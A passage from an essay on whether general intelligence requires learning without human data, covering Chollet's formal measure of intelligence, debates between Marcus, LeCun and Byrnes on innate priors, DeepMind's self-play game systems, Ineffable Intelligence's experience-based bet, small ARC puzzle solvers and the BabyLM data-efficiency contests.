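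Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, had used the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that no single system will ever predict how proteins fold, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and chat about your grandmother's visit. Byrnes replied that a general intelligence only has to be able to *build* a system for each of these. He imagines giving the young mathematician John von Neumann the relevant scientific literature, a laboratory, money to hire people and thirty years for each problem. Von Neumann might well have produced a protein-folding program, a robot traffic guard or a chemical factory. These jobs have almost nothing in common, but working out what system would do each one and building it takes many of the same abilities. An AGI of this kind that couldn't predict how proteins fold would download AlphaFold or, if AlphaFold didn't exist, read textbooks and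 try to invent it.

This is a good answer to Richards, whose argument concerns a fixed set of skills. In *“Artificial General Intelligence”: an extremely brief FAQ*, Byrnes adds that future algorithms will be able to do what human brains can, such as piloting a remote-controlled robot skilfully after very little practice. He says that ChatGPT is definitely not such an AI. One commenter on the FAQ thought the difference was only one of degree, and that longer memory, better reasoning and a robot body could remove it.

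Byrnes's examples set a very high standard. In the comments on the LessWrong post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, one participant agrees with him that the ability to work things out matters, but objects that he demands it "at a human-genius level". Most people would not invent AlphaFold in thirty years, even with a laboratory. But the ability comes in degrees, and somebody who works out how to mend a bicycle without instructions has some of it. Using it is also compatible with learning from human data. Von Neumann can read everything that other scientists have written, and at the start he lacks only a solution to the problem.

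### Chollet's measure of intelligence

A good measure of the ability to learn would have to separate it from stored skill. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives a formal definition that tries to do this. Chollet objects to benchmarks because developers can produce skill on them with enough training data, and the same objection applies to programmed-in knowledge.

His simplest example is a lookup table that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, with a good move for each. In a new situation, it uses the move from the most similar stored one. With enough data it could play any video game well, but it would have learned nothing useful for any other task. OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, is a less extreme case. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but within days of the public getting access to it, players who weren't champions found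 reliable ways to beat it. Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people, because nobody is born knowing chess and a strong player must have learned it.

In Chollet's scheme, a learner practises a task and then produces a program for it. The program stays fixed while a tester scores it on new situations, and the program's average score is its *skill*. When the program is a trained neural network, the learner includes the training procedure, and Chollet attributes intelligence to the learner rather than to the network.

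The other three quantities are amounts of information about the solution. Let $S$ be the shortest program that reaches the required skill, and let $H(S)$ be its length in bits. (This is the Kolmogorov complexity from Legg and Hutter's formula, with a different letter.) $H(S \mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that can produce $S$ with the help of $X$. If $X$ already contains $S$, that length is close to zero. In simplified notation, Chollet defines:

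$$P = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid L_0)}{H(S)}$$

$$E = \frac{1}{H(S)} \sum_t \Big[ H(S \mid L_t) - H(S \mid L_t, D_t) \Big]$$

$$G = \frac{H(S \mid B, L_0)}{H(S)}$$

$L_0$ is the learner before training, $L_t$ is the learner at step $t$, and $D_t$ is the data it receives at that step. $B$ is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations.

$P$ stands for *priors*, the share of the solution that the learner has at the start. Only relevant information counts, so a chess learner is barely penalized for knowing the history of France. $E$ stands for *experience*, the useful information in each step that the learner hasn't yet absorbed. Repeating a lesson therefore adds to a slow learner's total $E$, but not to that of a learner who understood it the first time.

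$G$ is *generalisation difficulty*. Chollet describes it as the share of the solution that $B$ and the initial learner explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained, and the rest of his definition requires the formula's version. $G$ is zero if the simplest program that fits the training data also works on the test. Suppose a learner sees two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. If the next point is −0.1 and its label is true, that rule fails, but a longer program that remembers both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concludes that the shortest program that fits past data sometimes prepares a learner poorly for new situations.

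The whole measure is:

$$I = \underset{T}{\operatorname{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{G}{P + E} \right]$$

The average is over every task $T$ in a chosen scope. $\theta_T$ is the required level of skill, and $\omega_T$ is the value the tester places on reaching it. Each $C$ is a course of training that gets the learner to that level, and $p_C$ is its probability. A learner that succeeds only half the time gets about half the credit. Chollet also gives a version that uses the highest skill the learner can reach instead of a fixed requirement.

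### Equal skill, different experience

Suppose the shortest good strategy for a new game is 1,000 bits long. Two learners each start with 100 of those bits and take a course that teaches ten ideas, each worth 60 bits. Both reach the required skill, and for simplicity $\omega$ and $\theta$ are 1.

The quick learner needs one lesson for each idea, so it receives 600 useful bits and its experience is 0.6. The slow learner needs ten lessons for each idea. Each repeat contains the same 60 bits, which count again because the learner hasn't absorbed them, so it receives 6,000 bits in total and its experience is 6. The other 300 bits of the strategy are in neither the course nor the learners' starting knowledge, so the generalisation difficulty is 0.3 for both. The table adds a third learner, which starts with 400 relevant bits and needs only 300 from the course, and a fourth, which has the whole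 strategy programmed in.

| Learner | Priors $P$ | Experience $E$ | Difficulty $G$ | Score $G/(P+E)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| Slow | 0.1 | 6.0 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Better prepared | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| Fully programmed | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four play equally well, so a test of skill alone would not distinguish them. On Chollet's measure, the quick learner scores nearly nine times as high as the slow one, and the fully programmed one scores zero because it has nothing left to learn.

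The better-prepared learner has the same score as the quick one, although it started with four times as much knowledge of the game. The formula adds priors and experience, so exchanging 300 bits of one for 300 bits of the other doesn't change the score. Chollet's definition therefore gives no special credit for starting from scratch.

Nobody can calculate these scores exactly for a real system, for the same reason that nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's. The formula also ignores computing time and energy, so a learner that needed ten examples and the output of a power station would score higher than one that needed twenty examples and ran on a phone. Chollet lists computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that researchers could add.

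*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue replying to Chollet, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. That seems fair, since we also call people intelligent for making good use of what they learned long ago. But an account of generality needs to cover tasks that are new to a system, and on those tasks efficient learning matters much more than stored skill.

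### Core knowledge

Since nobody can measure priors in bits, Chollet proposes holding them constant. Testers would list the knowledge that people are born with and write problems that require nothing else. He takes his list from core knowledge, a theory associated with the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, which holds that infants start with a few basic notions:

- Objects hold together, continue to exist when out of sight, and affect one another by contact.
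- Some objects are agents, which have goals and pursue them fairly efficiently.
- Small numbers of things can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, and an inside and an outside.

The list doesn't include language, learned symbols such as arrows, or learned concepts such as "cat". Chollet wrote his own set of puzzles, ARC, on this principle. He says that an AI with more built-in knowledge than the list contains should not take such a test, while one with less could take it at a disadvantage.

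Chollet doesn't want testers to correct for inborn ways of learning, as they would for inborn knowledge, because ways of learning are part of the intelligence that the test is meant to measure. A brain may assume, for example, that causes come before effects or that complicated things consist of simpler parts. However, he admits that the boundary between knowledge and ways of learning is subjective. The brain's machinery for navigation could count as knowledge about space or as a specialised method for learning about it.

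The list is also provisional. Spelke told Marcus there are at least six systems, including one for social beings and separate kinds of geometry for navigation and for recognising objects. If Byrnes is right about the cortex, whatever is truly inborn on either list must come from somewhere else, such as the brainstem, and infants must learn the rest very early.

### Does anything general learn from nothing?

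The no-free-lunch theorem is a strong argument against learning without assumptions, though a weak one against general learning. Anything that learns to do better than chance must favour some patterns over others before it starts.

Marcus describes an agent's cognition as depending on four things: its inborn algorithms, its inborn ways of representing things, its inborn knowledge and its experience. A true blank slate would have no inborn knowledge or representations, and only a minimal learning rule. DeepMind had used the phrase *tabula rasa*, or blank slate, for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, in a paper whose title said that it had mastered Go "without human knowledge". Marcus objects that the programmers built in a great deal:

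- the rules of the game and the structure of the board;
- tree search, a procedure for exploring moves and the replies to them;
- convolution, a kind of wiring that lets a network recognise the same pattern anywhere on the board;
- in AlphaGo Zero, a procedure that exploits the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections.

AlphaZero's chess version did not use rotated positions, because a rotated chess position is not equivalent to the original. People who already knew chess made that choice.

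Marcus compares these programs with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which had no built-in rules, board or tree search. He guesses that DeepMind tried the Atari system on Go and that it failed. If he is right that the Atari system couldn't have matched AlphaGo, some of AlphaGo's success came from what its programmers built in.

Marcus is clearly right that AlphaZero had prior knowledge of its tasks. This doesn't show that it needed human examples, because being given the rules of Go is very different from being trained on good players' games. In the first table's terms, DeepMind's claim was accurate about game records and weights, but "without human knowledge" was too broad. Marcus adds that each version of the program could play only one game on one board size, whereas people can learn the rules of a new game quickly.

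Marcus argues more broadly that AI will probably need much more inborn machinery to become general. He proposed ten candidates, including causality, representations of objects and an ability to weigh costs against benefits. In a 2017 debate, LeCun said that none of them had to be innate. Marcus answers by citing LeCun's own 1989 paper on convolution, which started from the premise that good generalisation requires some built-in knowledge of the task. But convolution is a much weaker assumption than a ready-made concept of an object, so LeCun could accept the first and reject the second without contradicting himself.

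Marcus calls this part of his case speculative, since nobody had systematically searched for the most useful kinds of inborn knowledge. He also expected language understanding to need built-in operations on syntactic trees. Language models have since learned to write fluent, grammatical text without such operations, though they needed vastly more text than a child hears. That fits quite well with Chollet's formula, in which more experience can make up for weaker priors.

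### Is evolution pretraining or design?

People get their priors from evolution. If evolution is a kind of pretraining, even a newborn has had an enormous amount of it, and it would be strange to require a machine to start with less. But if evolution is more like designing a learning algorithm, a baby starts learning from scratch at birth, and a pretrained network has a head start over it.

The case for pretraining is that evolution has given animals knowledge as well as ways of learning. Some animals can walk within moments of birth. As Marcus points out, a baby ibex on a cliff can't learn everything by trial and error, because a fall could kill it. Somehow, facts about gravity, predators and faces passed from the environment into the genome, and from there into a brain that can use them immediately. The effect resembles that of training a model on old data before giving it new data.

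The case for treating evolution as design rather than pretraining is that it can pass on very little information through genes. Chollet calls evolution an extremely low-bandwidth way of moving information from the world into genes. It can record only what affects survival and stays the same for long enough, which may be why other species share most of our core knowledge. The genome has to specify the whole body in a gigabyte. A network with ten billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up twenty gigabytes, and pretraining sets every weight. File size is only a rough guide to how much a system knows, but our genes have no room for algebra, English and the rules of chess. Byrnes rejects the phrase "evolutionary pretraining" for the cortex because he thinks the connections there start out random.

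Evolution may also have provided the goals for learning. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* sympathetically describes Byrnes's view that one part of the brain learns and another steers it. The article's author had earlier proposed that evolution built many specific cost functions, or measures of error, which train different parts of the cortex to learn what the animal needs. A machine-learning engineer does something similar by choosing what to reward, which strongly influences the model's weights without setting them directly.

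Marcus dislikes comparing evolution to pretraining for another reason. If "learning" covers any change over time, he says, it covers rock formations too. He thinks evolution produces machinery with prior knowledge built in, and that this knowledge is innate even if we call the process learning. The dispute is partly about the word, but his main point holds however we define it. People have priors because of their long evolutionary history, so that history doesn't show that a machine can do without them.

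Each comparison seems right for a different part of the brain. The mouse's bird detector works without any training, so it is more like a finished program than a learning algorithm. For the cortex, the comparison with design is better, at least if Byrnes is mostly right. An adult's knowledge of engineering or law fits neither comparison, because it came from other people during the adult's lifetime. In that respect, it resembles what a language model gets from pretraining more than anything in the genome does.

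### What an AGI could reasonably have to start without

Requiring AGI to learn without human data would be strange, because every educated adult would fail that requirement, including Byrnes's example of von Neumann with his library. People can manage without some human data. Marcus mentions deaf children who have no language to copy and invent their own. But we don't consider a child less generally intelligent for learning to speak from its parents.

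Requiring a finished system to have started from random weights would make even less sense. If an engineer copies a trained network's weights into a second machine, the copy has never learned anything, but it can learn exactly what the original can. If one is general, so is the other. Researchers can use random starting weights to find out where an ability came from, but those weights aren't part of the ability.

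That leaves knowledge of the task. An AGI should be able to become competent at tasks that neither it nor its developers prepared for, which is also Chollet's condition for a good test. People would meet this requirement even with their core knowledge and schooling, but a bundle of narrow programs would not, however many jobs it could do at the start. The requirement has to be a matter of degree, because a learner with no assumptions could learn nothing and every new game is a little like some old one. It also has to limit experience, because otherwise a system that needed 45,000 years of practice to learn chess could count as able to learn it.

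Whether a system used human data or pretrained weights still matters when interpreting its results. When a system has been trained on a large part of what people have written, it is hard to know whether a task is new to it. AlphaZero avoids that problem because it trained without human games, but its programmers specified which game it would play.

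## Can a system that learns without human data become general?

The best evidence that a machine can learn without human examples comes from board games. In October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing against itself. AlphaZero followed that December and MuZero in 2019. All three use the same basic method, but each needed less help from its programmers than the one before.

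### Self-play with search

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a board position and the moves leading up to it. It gives each possible move a probability, which is a first guess at how good the move is, and it gives the position a value, which is a forecast of who will win. The network's weights start out random, so at first neither output is useful.

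Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows a line of moves and replies, favouring moves that have scored well so far, moves that the network rates highly and moves that earlier simulations have rarely tried. When it reaches a position that isn't in the search yet, the network evaluates that position, and the result counts towards the average score of every move that led there. Good moves attract more simulations, so each move's share of the simulations is usually a better guide than the network's initial rating. The program uses these shares to choose its move. It plays both sides until the game ends and the rules determine a winner.

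Training then adjusts the weights to reduce this penalty for each position:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and $v$ is the network's forecast of it. The search assigns move $a$ the probability $\pi_a$, and the network assigns it $p_a$. The last term penalizes large values of the network's weights, $\theta$.

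Suppose there are two moves, and the network gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. The search finds a strong reply to A, so it runs 400 simulations on A and 1,200 on B, which are shares of 0.25 and 0.75. The middle term is then about 1.75, and it would fall to 0.56 if the network matched the search exactly. Training moves the network's probabilities toward the search's shares. The next search then starts from a better first guess and reaches further ahead, which produces a better target for the network.

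When a program learns only by playing itself, the rules of the game prevent it from reinforcing its own mistakes, because they give the correct result of each finished game however badly both sides played. The network can learn to judge positions near the end of a game first, and then the earlier positions that lead to them.

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was capturing stones greedily, like a beginner. After 36 hours it had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. By then it had played 4.9 million games against itself, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program that was stronger than AlphaGo Lee and had used human data.

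Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It played better than the self-taught network at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught network overtook it as a player within 24 hours. Silver and Hassabis explain in *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) that the self-taught program was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". In Go, at least, training on human games gave an early advantage but wasn't necessary.

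### One algorithm, many separate players

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go with nearly the same method. AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, the shogi program Elmo in under two hours, and the Go program AlphaGo Lee in eight. These times depended on 5,000 specialised chips generating games in parallel. In 100-game matches, the fully trained versions won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, and won 90, lost 8 and drew 2 against Elmo. AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining far fewer positions, about 80,000 a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

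AlphaZero still relied on a simulator, a program that contains the rules. For each move its search considered, the simulator worked out the resulting board, listed the legal replies and checked whether the game was over. MuZero replaces all of this with a learned model, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019). The network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers. For each move it considers, it predicts the next list, the immediate reward, the likely winner or future score, and the most promising moves. The numbers don't have to represent a board, as long as these predictions are accurate.

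| What the program started with | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of human games | No | No | No |
| Rules for looking ahead | Yes | Yes | No |
| List of legal moves | Throughout the search | Throughout the search | Only for the actual position |
| A layout for the board or screen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A score or result to maximise | Yes | Yes | Yes |

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also learned 57 Atari video games, with a median score about 20 times that of human testers. Longer searches kept improving its play at Go, but in Atari the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations per move, perhaps because its learned model made less accurate predictions there.

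*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that "it is possible to be general *and* strong". This is true of the algorithm, but not of any player it produced. Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, starting from random weights, so the shogi network did not benefit from what the chess network had learned. Combining the three networks in one program with a menu would produce another bundle of narrow programs.

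Chollet's measure applies to the algorithm, which is more general than Deep Blue because it can produce a strong player for any of a large class of games. But a person has to connect it to each new game, choose how to represent the board and supply the score. It also needs a lot of experience to learn. MuZero's best Atari results took 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play. A version designed to learn from less data took 200 million frames, or more than five weeks, and its median score was about seven times that of the human testers.

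### StarCraft and the problem of finding a good plan

DeepMind's AlphaStar needed human examples. It plays StarCraft II, a video game in which each player builds an economy and an army while seeing only part of the map. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that a player has about $10^{26}$ possible choices at each step. A match has thousands of steps, and the main reward comes only at the end.

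This makes new strategies very hard to find by trial and error. Suppose an agent has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it will use them badly and lose, so training will steer it away from aircraft even if they would be better when used well. To discover that they are better, it would have to build them and use them well before it had gained anything from them. If that took ten unusual decisions in a row, and the agent made each with a probability of one in a hundred, it would happen about once in $10^{20}$ attempts.

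AlphaStar therefore began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games, or roughly 18 years of play if each lasted ten minutes. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players. It then improved by reinforcement learning in a league of agents, some trained only to find weaknesses in the others. The league was necessary because ordinary self-play can cycle through strategies without improving, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The league ran for 44 days, with 16,000 matches in progress at any time for each agent in training. If the matches ran at normal speed, that is about 1,900 years of play per agent. The final version ranked above 99.8% of players.

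Human data remained important after the imitation stage. During reinforcement learning, AlphaStar was penalized for straying too far from human-like play and sometimes earned extra reward for following a build order from a human game. Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of human data in a smaller experiment, using the kind of rating used in chess. An agent that used human data in all these ways reached 1540, and one that used it only to set its starting weights reached 1020. An agent trained without human data reached 149, well below the 418 of the game's "very easy" computer opponent.

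The experiment shows that success at Go doesn't automatically carry over to games that require longer plans and involve hidden information, even when a computer can play them millions of times. It doesn't prove that learning StarCraft from nothing is impossible, because it used only one map and one match-up, with much less training than the full system had.

### Knowledge that comes from other people

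Another objection to generalizing from AlphaGo Zero is that Go is unusual, because the board and the moves contain everything a player needs. Some people took the program's success as a sign that a general AI could improve quickly by itself, without drawing on a large economy of other people's ideas and products. But most of what people know comes from what others have told them or written down. Nobody could work out facts about China without relying on anything they had heard or read, and a general AI would be in the same position.

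This problem differs from the one in StarCraft, where an agent with unlimited time could in principle discover every good strategy because the game contains them all. An agent in a simulated room would never learn the population of Shanghai, however long it trained, unless someone had included that information in the simulation.

The objection is a convincing argument that an AI couldn't know most of what people know without any human data, but a much weaker argument that it couldn't become general without such data. Someone who has never heard of China can learn about it from a book. Similarly, a machine might develop general abilities through its own experience and then learn facts by reading, as a child does after a few years of handling objects. But the machine would first have to learn to read, and neither AlphaZero nor MuZero shows that self-play can produce an agent able to do so.

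Human testimony includes methods as well as facts. Scientists learn from each other how to run a controlled experiment, and they would get much less done if each had to reinvent the idea. An agent that used no such help could still be general, but it would probably progress very slowly.

### Training in many worlds

An agent that trains on many different tasks might become able to do a wide range of things with a single network, whereas AlphaZero used a separate network for each game. In 2021 DeepMind tried this in XLand, a simulated environment that generates a wide variety of three-dimensional games. Its agents learned by reinforcement learning and could then play games they hadn't trained on, such as capture-the-flag. This is closer to generality than anything AlphaZero did, because the same weights handled both familiar and new games. However, every game took place in the same kind of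 world, with similar objects and the same available actions, so the agents couldn't attempt a task outside XLand, such as a crossword.

DiscoRL (2025), a more recent project, uses machine learning to discover a reinforcement-learning algorithm rather than to train a better player. According to a commentary listed in Gwern.net's "meta-learning" directory, the algorithm outperformed human-designed ones, including on some tasks that were new to it. If the improvement holds across very different tasks, it would make the learner itself more general. But each agent would still have to be trained with the algorithm, so this result, too, is about the learning procedure rather than one broadly competent system.

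### The bet on experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI trained on human data is approaching a limit. They expect future agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. The reward would come from measurable effects in the world rather than from a person's opinion of whether an answer looks good. For example, a health assistant might learn from changes in a user's sleep and heart rate.

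Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that is trying to build such a system. Its investors Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin, of the venture capital firm Sequoia, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that its "superlearner" will discover all knowledge through its own experience, "from elementary motor skills to profound intellectual breakthroughs". They summarise the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." This is a much stricter condition than AlphaStar met. Three people who worked on AlphaStar have since joined the company.

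Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). Junhyuk Oh, one of the six new "cofounders," worked on DiscoRL and now runs reinforcement learning at the company. In June, Ineffable chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026).

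These announcements show that investors take the idea seriously, but they don't include a trained agent or a test result. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, was still estimating which field Ineffable's first result would come from, and gave mathematics or theoretical science a 15% chance. The company describes Ineffable as deliberately avoiding pressure to release products. In his founding note, Silver wrote that generative code and language were "in good hands" elsewhere. He told Wired that the plan involves putting agents inside simulations.

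EQT Ventures' *on a mission to make first contact with superintelligence* defends the bet on learning without human data by comparing it with evolution, which had "no pre-existing intelligence to imitate". The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence can only come from copying intelligence. But it gives little evidence about whether a company can repeat the process, because evolution had billions of years and a whole planet of organisms. And humans, evolution's most general product so far, depend heavily on copying the people around them as children.

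Another difficulty is that somebody has to decide what a simulator contains, and an agent trained in it can learn only about those things and their consequences. This isn't a problem in Go, because a simulator that follows the rules reproduces the whole game. But a simulated laboratory or city would leave out most of what makes the real one hard to predict.

Sutton himself makes a version of this argument. He cofounded a company called Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed, and Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's picture of the world will therefore always be partly wrong, and it has to keep learning for as long as it operates. Sutton and Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake". If they are right, no amount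 of training in a simulator can be enough. Silver could reply that a simulator only has to teach an agent how to learn, after which the agent could keep learning in the real world. XLand is modest evidence that this kind of transfer can happen between simulated games, but it is still unknown whether it can happen between a simulator and an ordinary workplace.

Continual learning would also address AlphaZero's need to train a new network for each game. When a neural network learns a second task, it often loses its skill at the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton says this is "totally curable" with the ideas behind his and Javed's continual backprop algorithm. A cure would let one agent accumulate skills over its lifetime, which is closer to how people learn than any system in the AlphaZero line.

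### Small systems that learn only from puzzles

Some programs that learn to solve Chollet's ARC puzzles need nothing like Ineffable's billion dollars, and anyone can train them at home. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. People wrote the puzzles, so these programs aren't free of human data in the strict sense that AlphaZero was, but they start without pretrained weights or the written record that language models learn from.

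The most extreme of these is CompressARC, which has 76,000 weights and resets them to random values for each puzzle. It trains only on that puzzle, for about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card, and looks for the shortest description of the grids. A short description has to use the rule that the grids share, so it can also fill in the missing answer. ARC Prize (2025), which runs the competition for these puzzles, reports that CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original set.

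The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) learns from many puzzles instead of one. It produces an initial answer and then improves it up to 16 times, using a network of seven million weights. It builds on an earlier system, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which also solved puzzles by repeated processing.

*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a simpler system that does about as well as TRM and better than HRM. It is a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, and its developer trained it from random weights in an hour and a half on one graphics card. Training it and running it on the test cost 67 cents in total. The system doesn't repeatedly process its answer as TRM does, so the developer doubts that this repetition explains TRM's success. The developer also objects to calling TRM a seven-million-weight model, because TRM trains more than 100 million other weights to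 represent its inputs.

| System | Design | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2, a harder set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 weights, one puzzle at a time | 20% | About 4% |
| TRM | Seven million main weights, repeated improvement | 45% | 8% |
| The 67-cent transformer | Eight layers, many puzzles together | 44% | 7% |
| AlexNot | No neural network | Not given | 13.33% |

These results are impressive for their sample efficiency. The transformer learned from only about a thousand puzzles and altered copies of them, such as recoloured ones. Each puzzle has a different rule and only a few examples, so a lookup table of past answers would be useless. Evidently a network can learn some abstract rules from a few examples without training on internet text.

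But its developer's experiments show how much it depends on favourable conditions. It trains on the example pairs from all the test puzzles together, though not on their hidden answers, which is a bit like letting a student study all the worked examples in an exam before answering any of the questions. The developer accepts that this is fair to criticise. When the system has to train on each puzzle separately, its score falls to 20%, the same as CompressARC's. The score also falls to 24% if the network treats each grid as a single line of cells, so part of its success comes from a human decision about how to represent the puzzles.

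AlexNot makes far more use of built-in knowledge. It has no neural network, and so no weights to train. Instead, as Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, it searches for short programs that reproduce the example grids. It keeps a population of candidate programs, changes them and favours those that fit better. Hand-written pattern-matchers, inspired by the core knowledge that Chollet wants testers to assume, guide which changes it tries. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 set, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle at a cost of $0.000035.

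Under Chollet's formula, this is legitimate but counts as relying on priors instead of experience. AlexNot's score of 13.33% therefore doesn't make it a better learner than the transformer, which scored 7% with much less built in. The two approaches may also be good at different puzzles. Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 competition with 24%, and the combination scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard.

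None of these systems comes close to being general. The transformer's developer points out that every concept in ARC's evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. A solver has to combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, which is a real but limited form of learning. The fall from 44% on the original set to 7% on the harder one suggests that even this ability doesn't extend very far. Like Chollet, the developer considers the skill ARC tests "necessary but not sufficient" for AGI.

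The methods may apply more widely than the puzzle solvers do. For example, Case and Danger adapted AlexNot to find equations in noisy data from physics, biology and business. But they had to build a separate version, just as DeepMind had to train a separate AlphaZero for shogi. The original AlexNot still takes and returns coloured grids, and it would need more engineering before it could attempt most of the jobs on Nilsson's list.

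## Does training on human data count against generality?

The systems that learn without human data are all fairly narrow. Language models will attempt almost anything a person asks, but they learned from a huge amount of human writing. Critics think this makes their breadth misleading. A model may have so many skills only because people have written down how to do so many things, and it may be poor at learning others.

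### The frozen-skills argument

Some critics define general intelligence as the ability to learn quickly from little experience, and argue that language models lack it no matter how many skills they have. Training builds those skills slowly, from a huge number of examples. After training ends, nothing the model does changes its weights.

When we say that somebody can play StarCraft, we usually mean that she could work out a reply to an opponent who tried something strange, perhaps after losing a few games. A program with fixed weights can't adjust like this, so people who play it often enough can learn to exploit its habits, as they did with OpenAI Five. Most jobs also change over time, so a worker who could only repeat what she knew on her first day would get steadily worse at hers.

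Many skills also leave few records. Therapists rarely record their sessions, because of privacy, and important business negotiations are confidential. A factory may have a machine that nobody has filmed. People learn these skills from colleagues and a few weeks of practice. If a model needs thousands of times as many examples as a person does, nobody can supply them, and more computing power won't help.

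This last point seems right about any skill that a model can acquire only through training. But mathematical results from 2026 have refuted another of the critics' claims, that language models had produced trillions of words without one correct new idea in any field. Critics could still say this in late 2025.

Bach's complaint about reading the whole internet is also about efficiency. He told Musser that current systems use vast amounts of computing power for even the simplest query, and that a better system would be "much more compact than us".

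### How much text does a child need?

Children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, a report on the first BabyLM contest, held in 2023. At 20,000 words a day, a child would take nearly 14 years to hear that many. The report estimated that language models typically needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much text and still did worse than people on many tests. The ratio has since grown to roughly 100,000 or more, because the largest models now train on tens of trillions of tokens, and 100 million words is only about 130 million tokens.

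This comparison is a bit unfair, because a model uses its text to learn chemistry, contract law and a dozen programming languages as well as English. A fairer one would give a model only as much text as a child hears, then test it on things children know. BabyLM entrants do roughly this. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a main track in which each model could train on at most 100 million words, going over them about ten times. The organisers' own selection of text included children's stories, film subtitles and transcripts of adults talking to children.

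Some of these models did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion weights at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". Evidently a network doesn't need an internet's worth of text to learn most English grammar. But none of the entries reached 60% on a similar test of everyday world knowledge, where guessing would score about 50%. They also did worse than people and the Llama model at tasks such as answering questions about a passage. Another study at the same workshop found that models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation.

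Progress on the main track has been slow, and none of the new entries in 2025 beat the previous year's winner on overall average. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes the fourth contest, which kept two English tracks and had another for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best grammar score in any of those three languages on the multilingual leaderboard was 80.75%, for English, on 6 May 2026.

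Children also see things and get answers when they speak, which may explain part of the gap. The contest has so far provided little evidence for this. The only 2025 entry that learned from pictures as well as text did worse than the organisers' own models, though the way they supplied the pictures may be part of the reason. Models that learned from a larger model's feedback generally did worse than models that learned from text alone.

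The critics are therefore right that training is a much less efficient way to learn about the world than whatever children do. On Chollet's measure, that inefficiency lowers a system's intelligence. But we can't infer from it how efficiently a model can learn after training.

### Is language "AGI-complete"?

Agüera y Arcas, who distinguishes next-word prediction from other narrow tasks, told Musser that language is "AGI-complete". The phrase is adapted from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class of problems if any method of solving it could be converted into a method for solving all the others.

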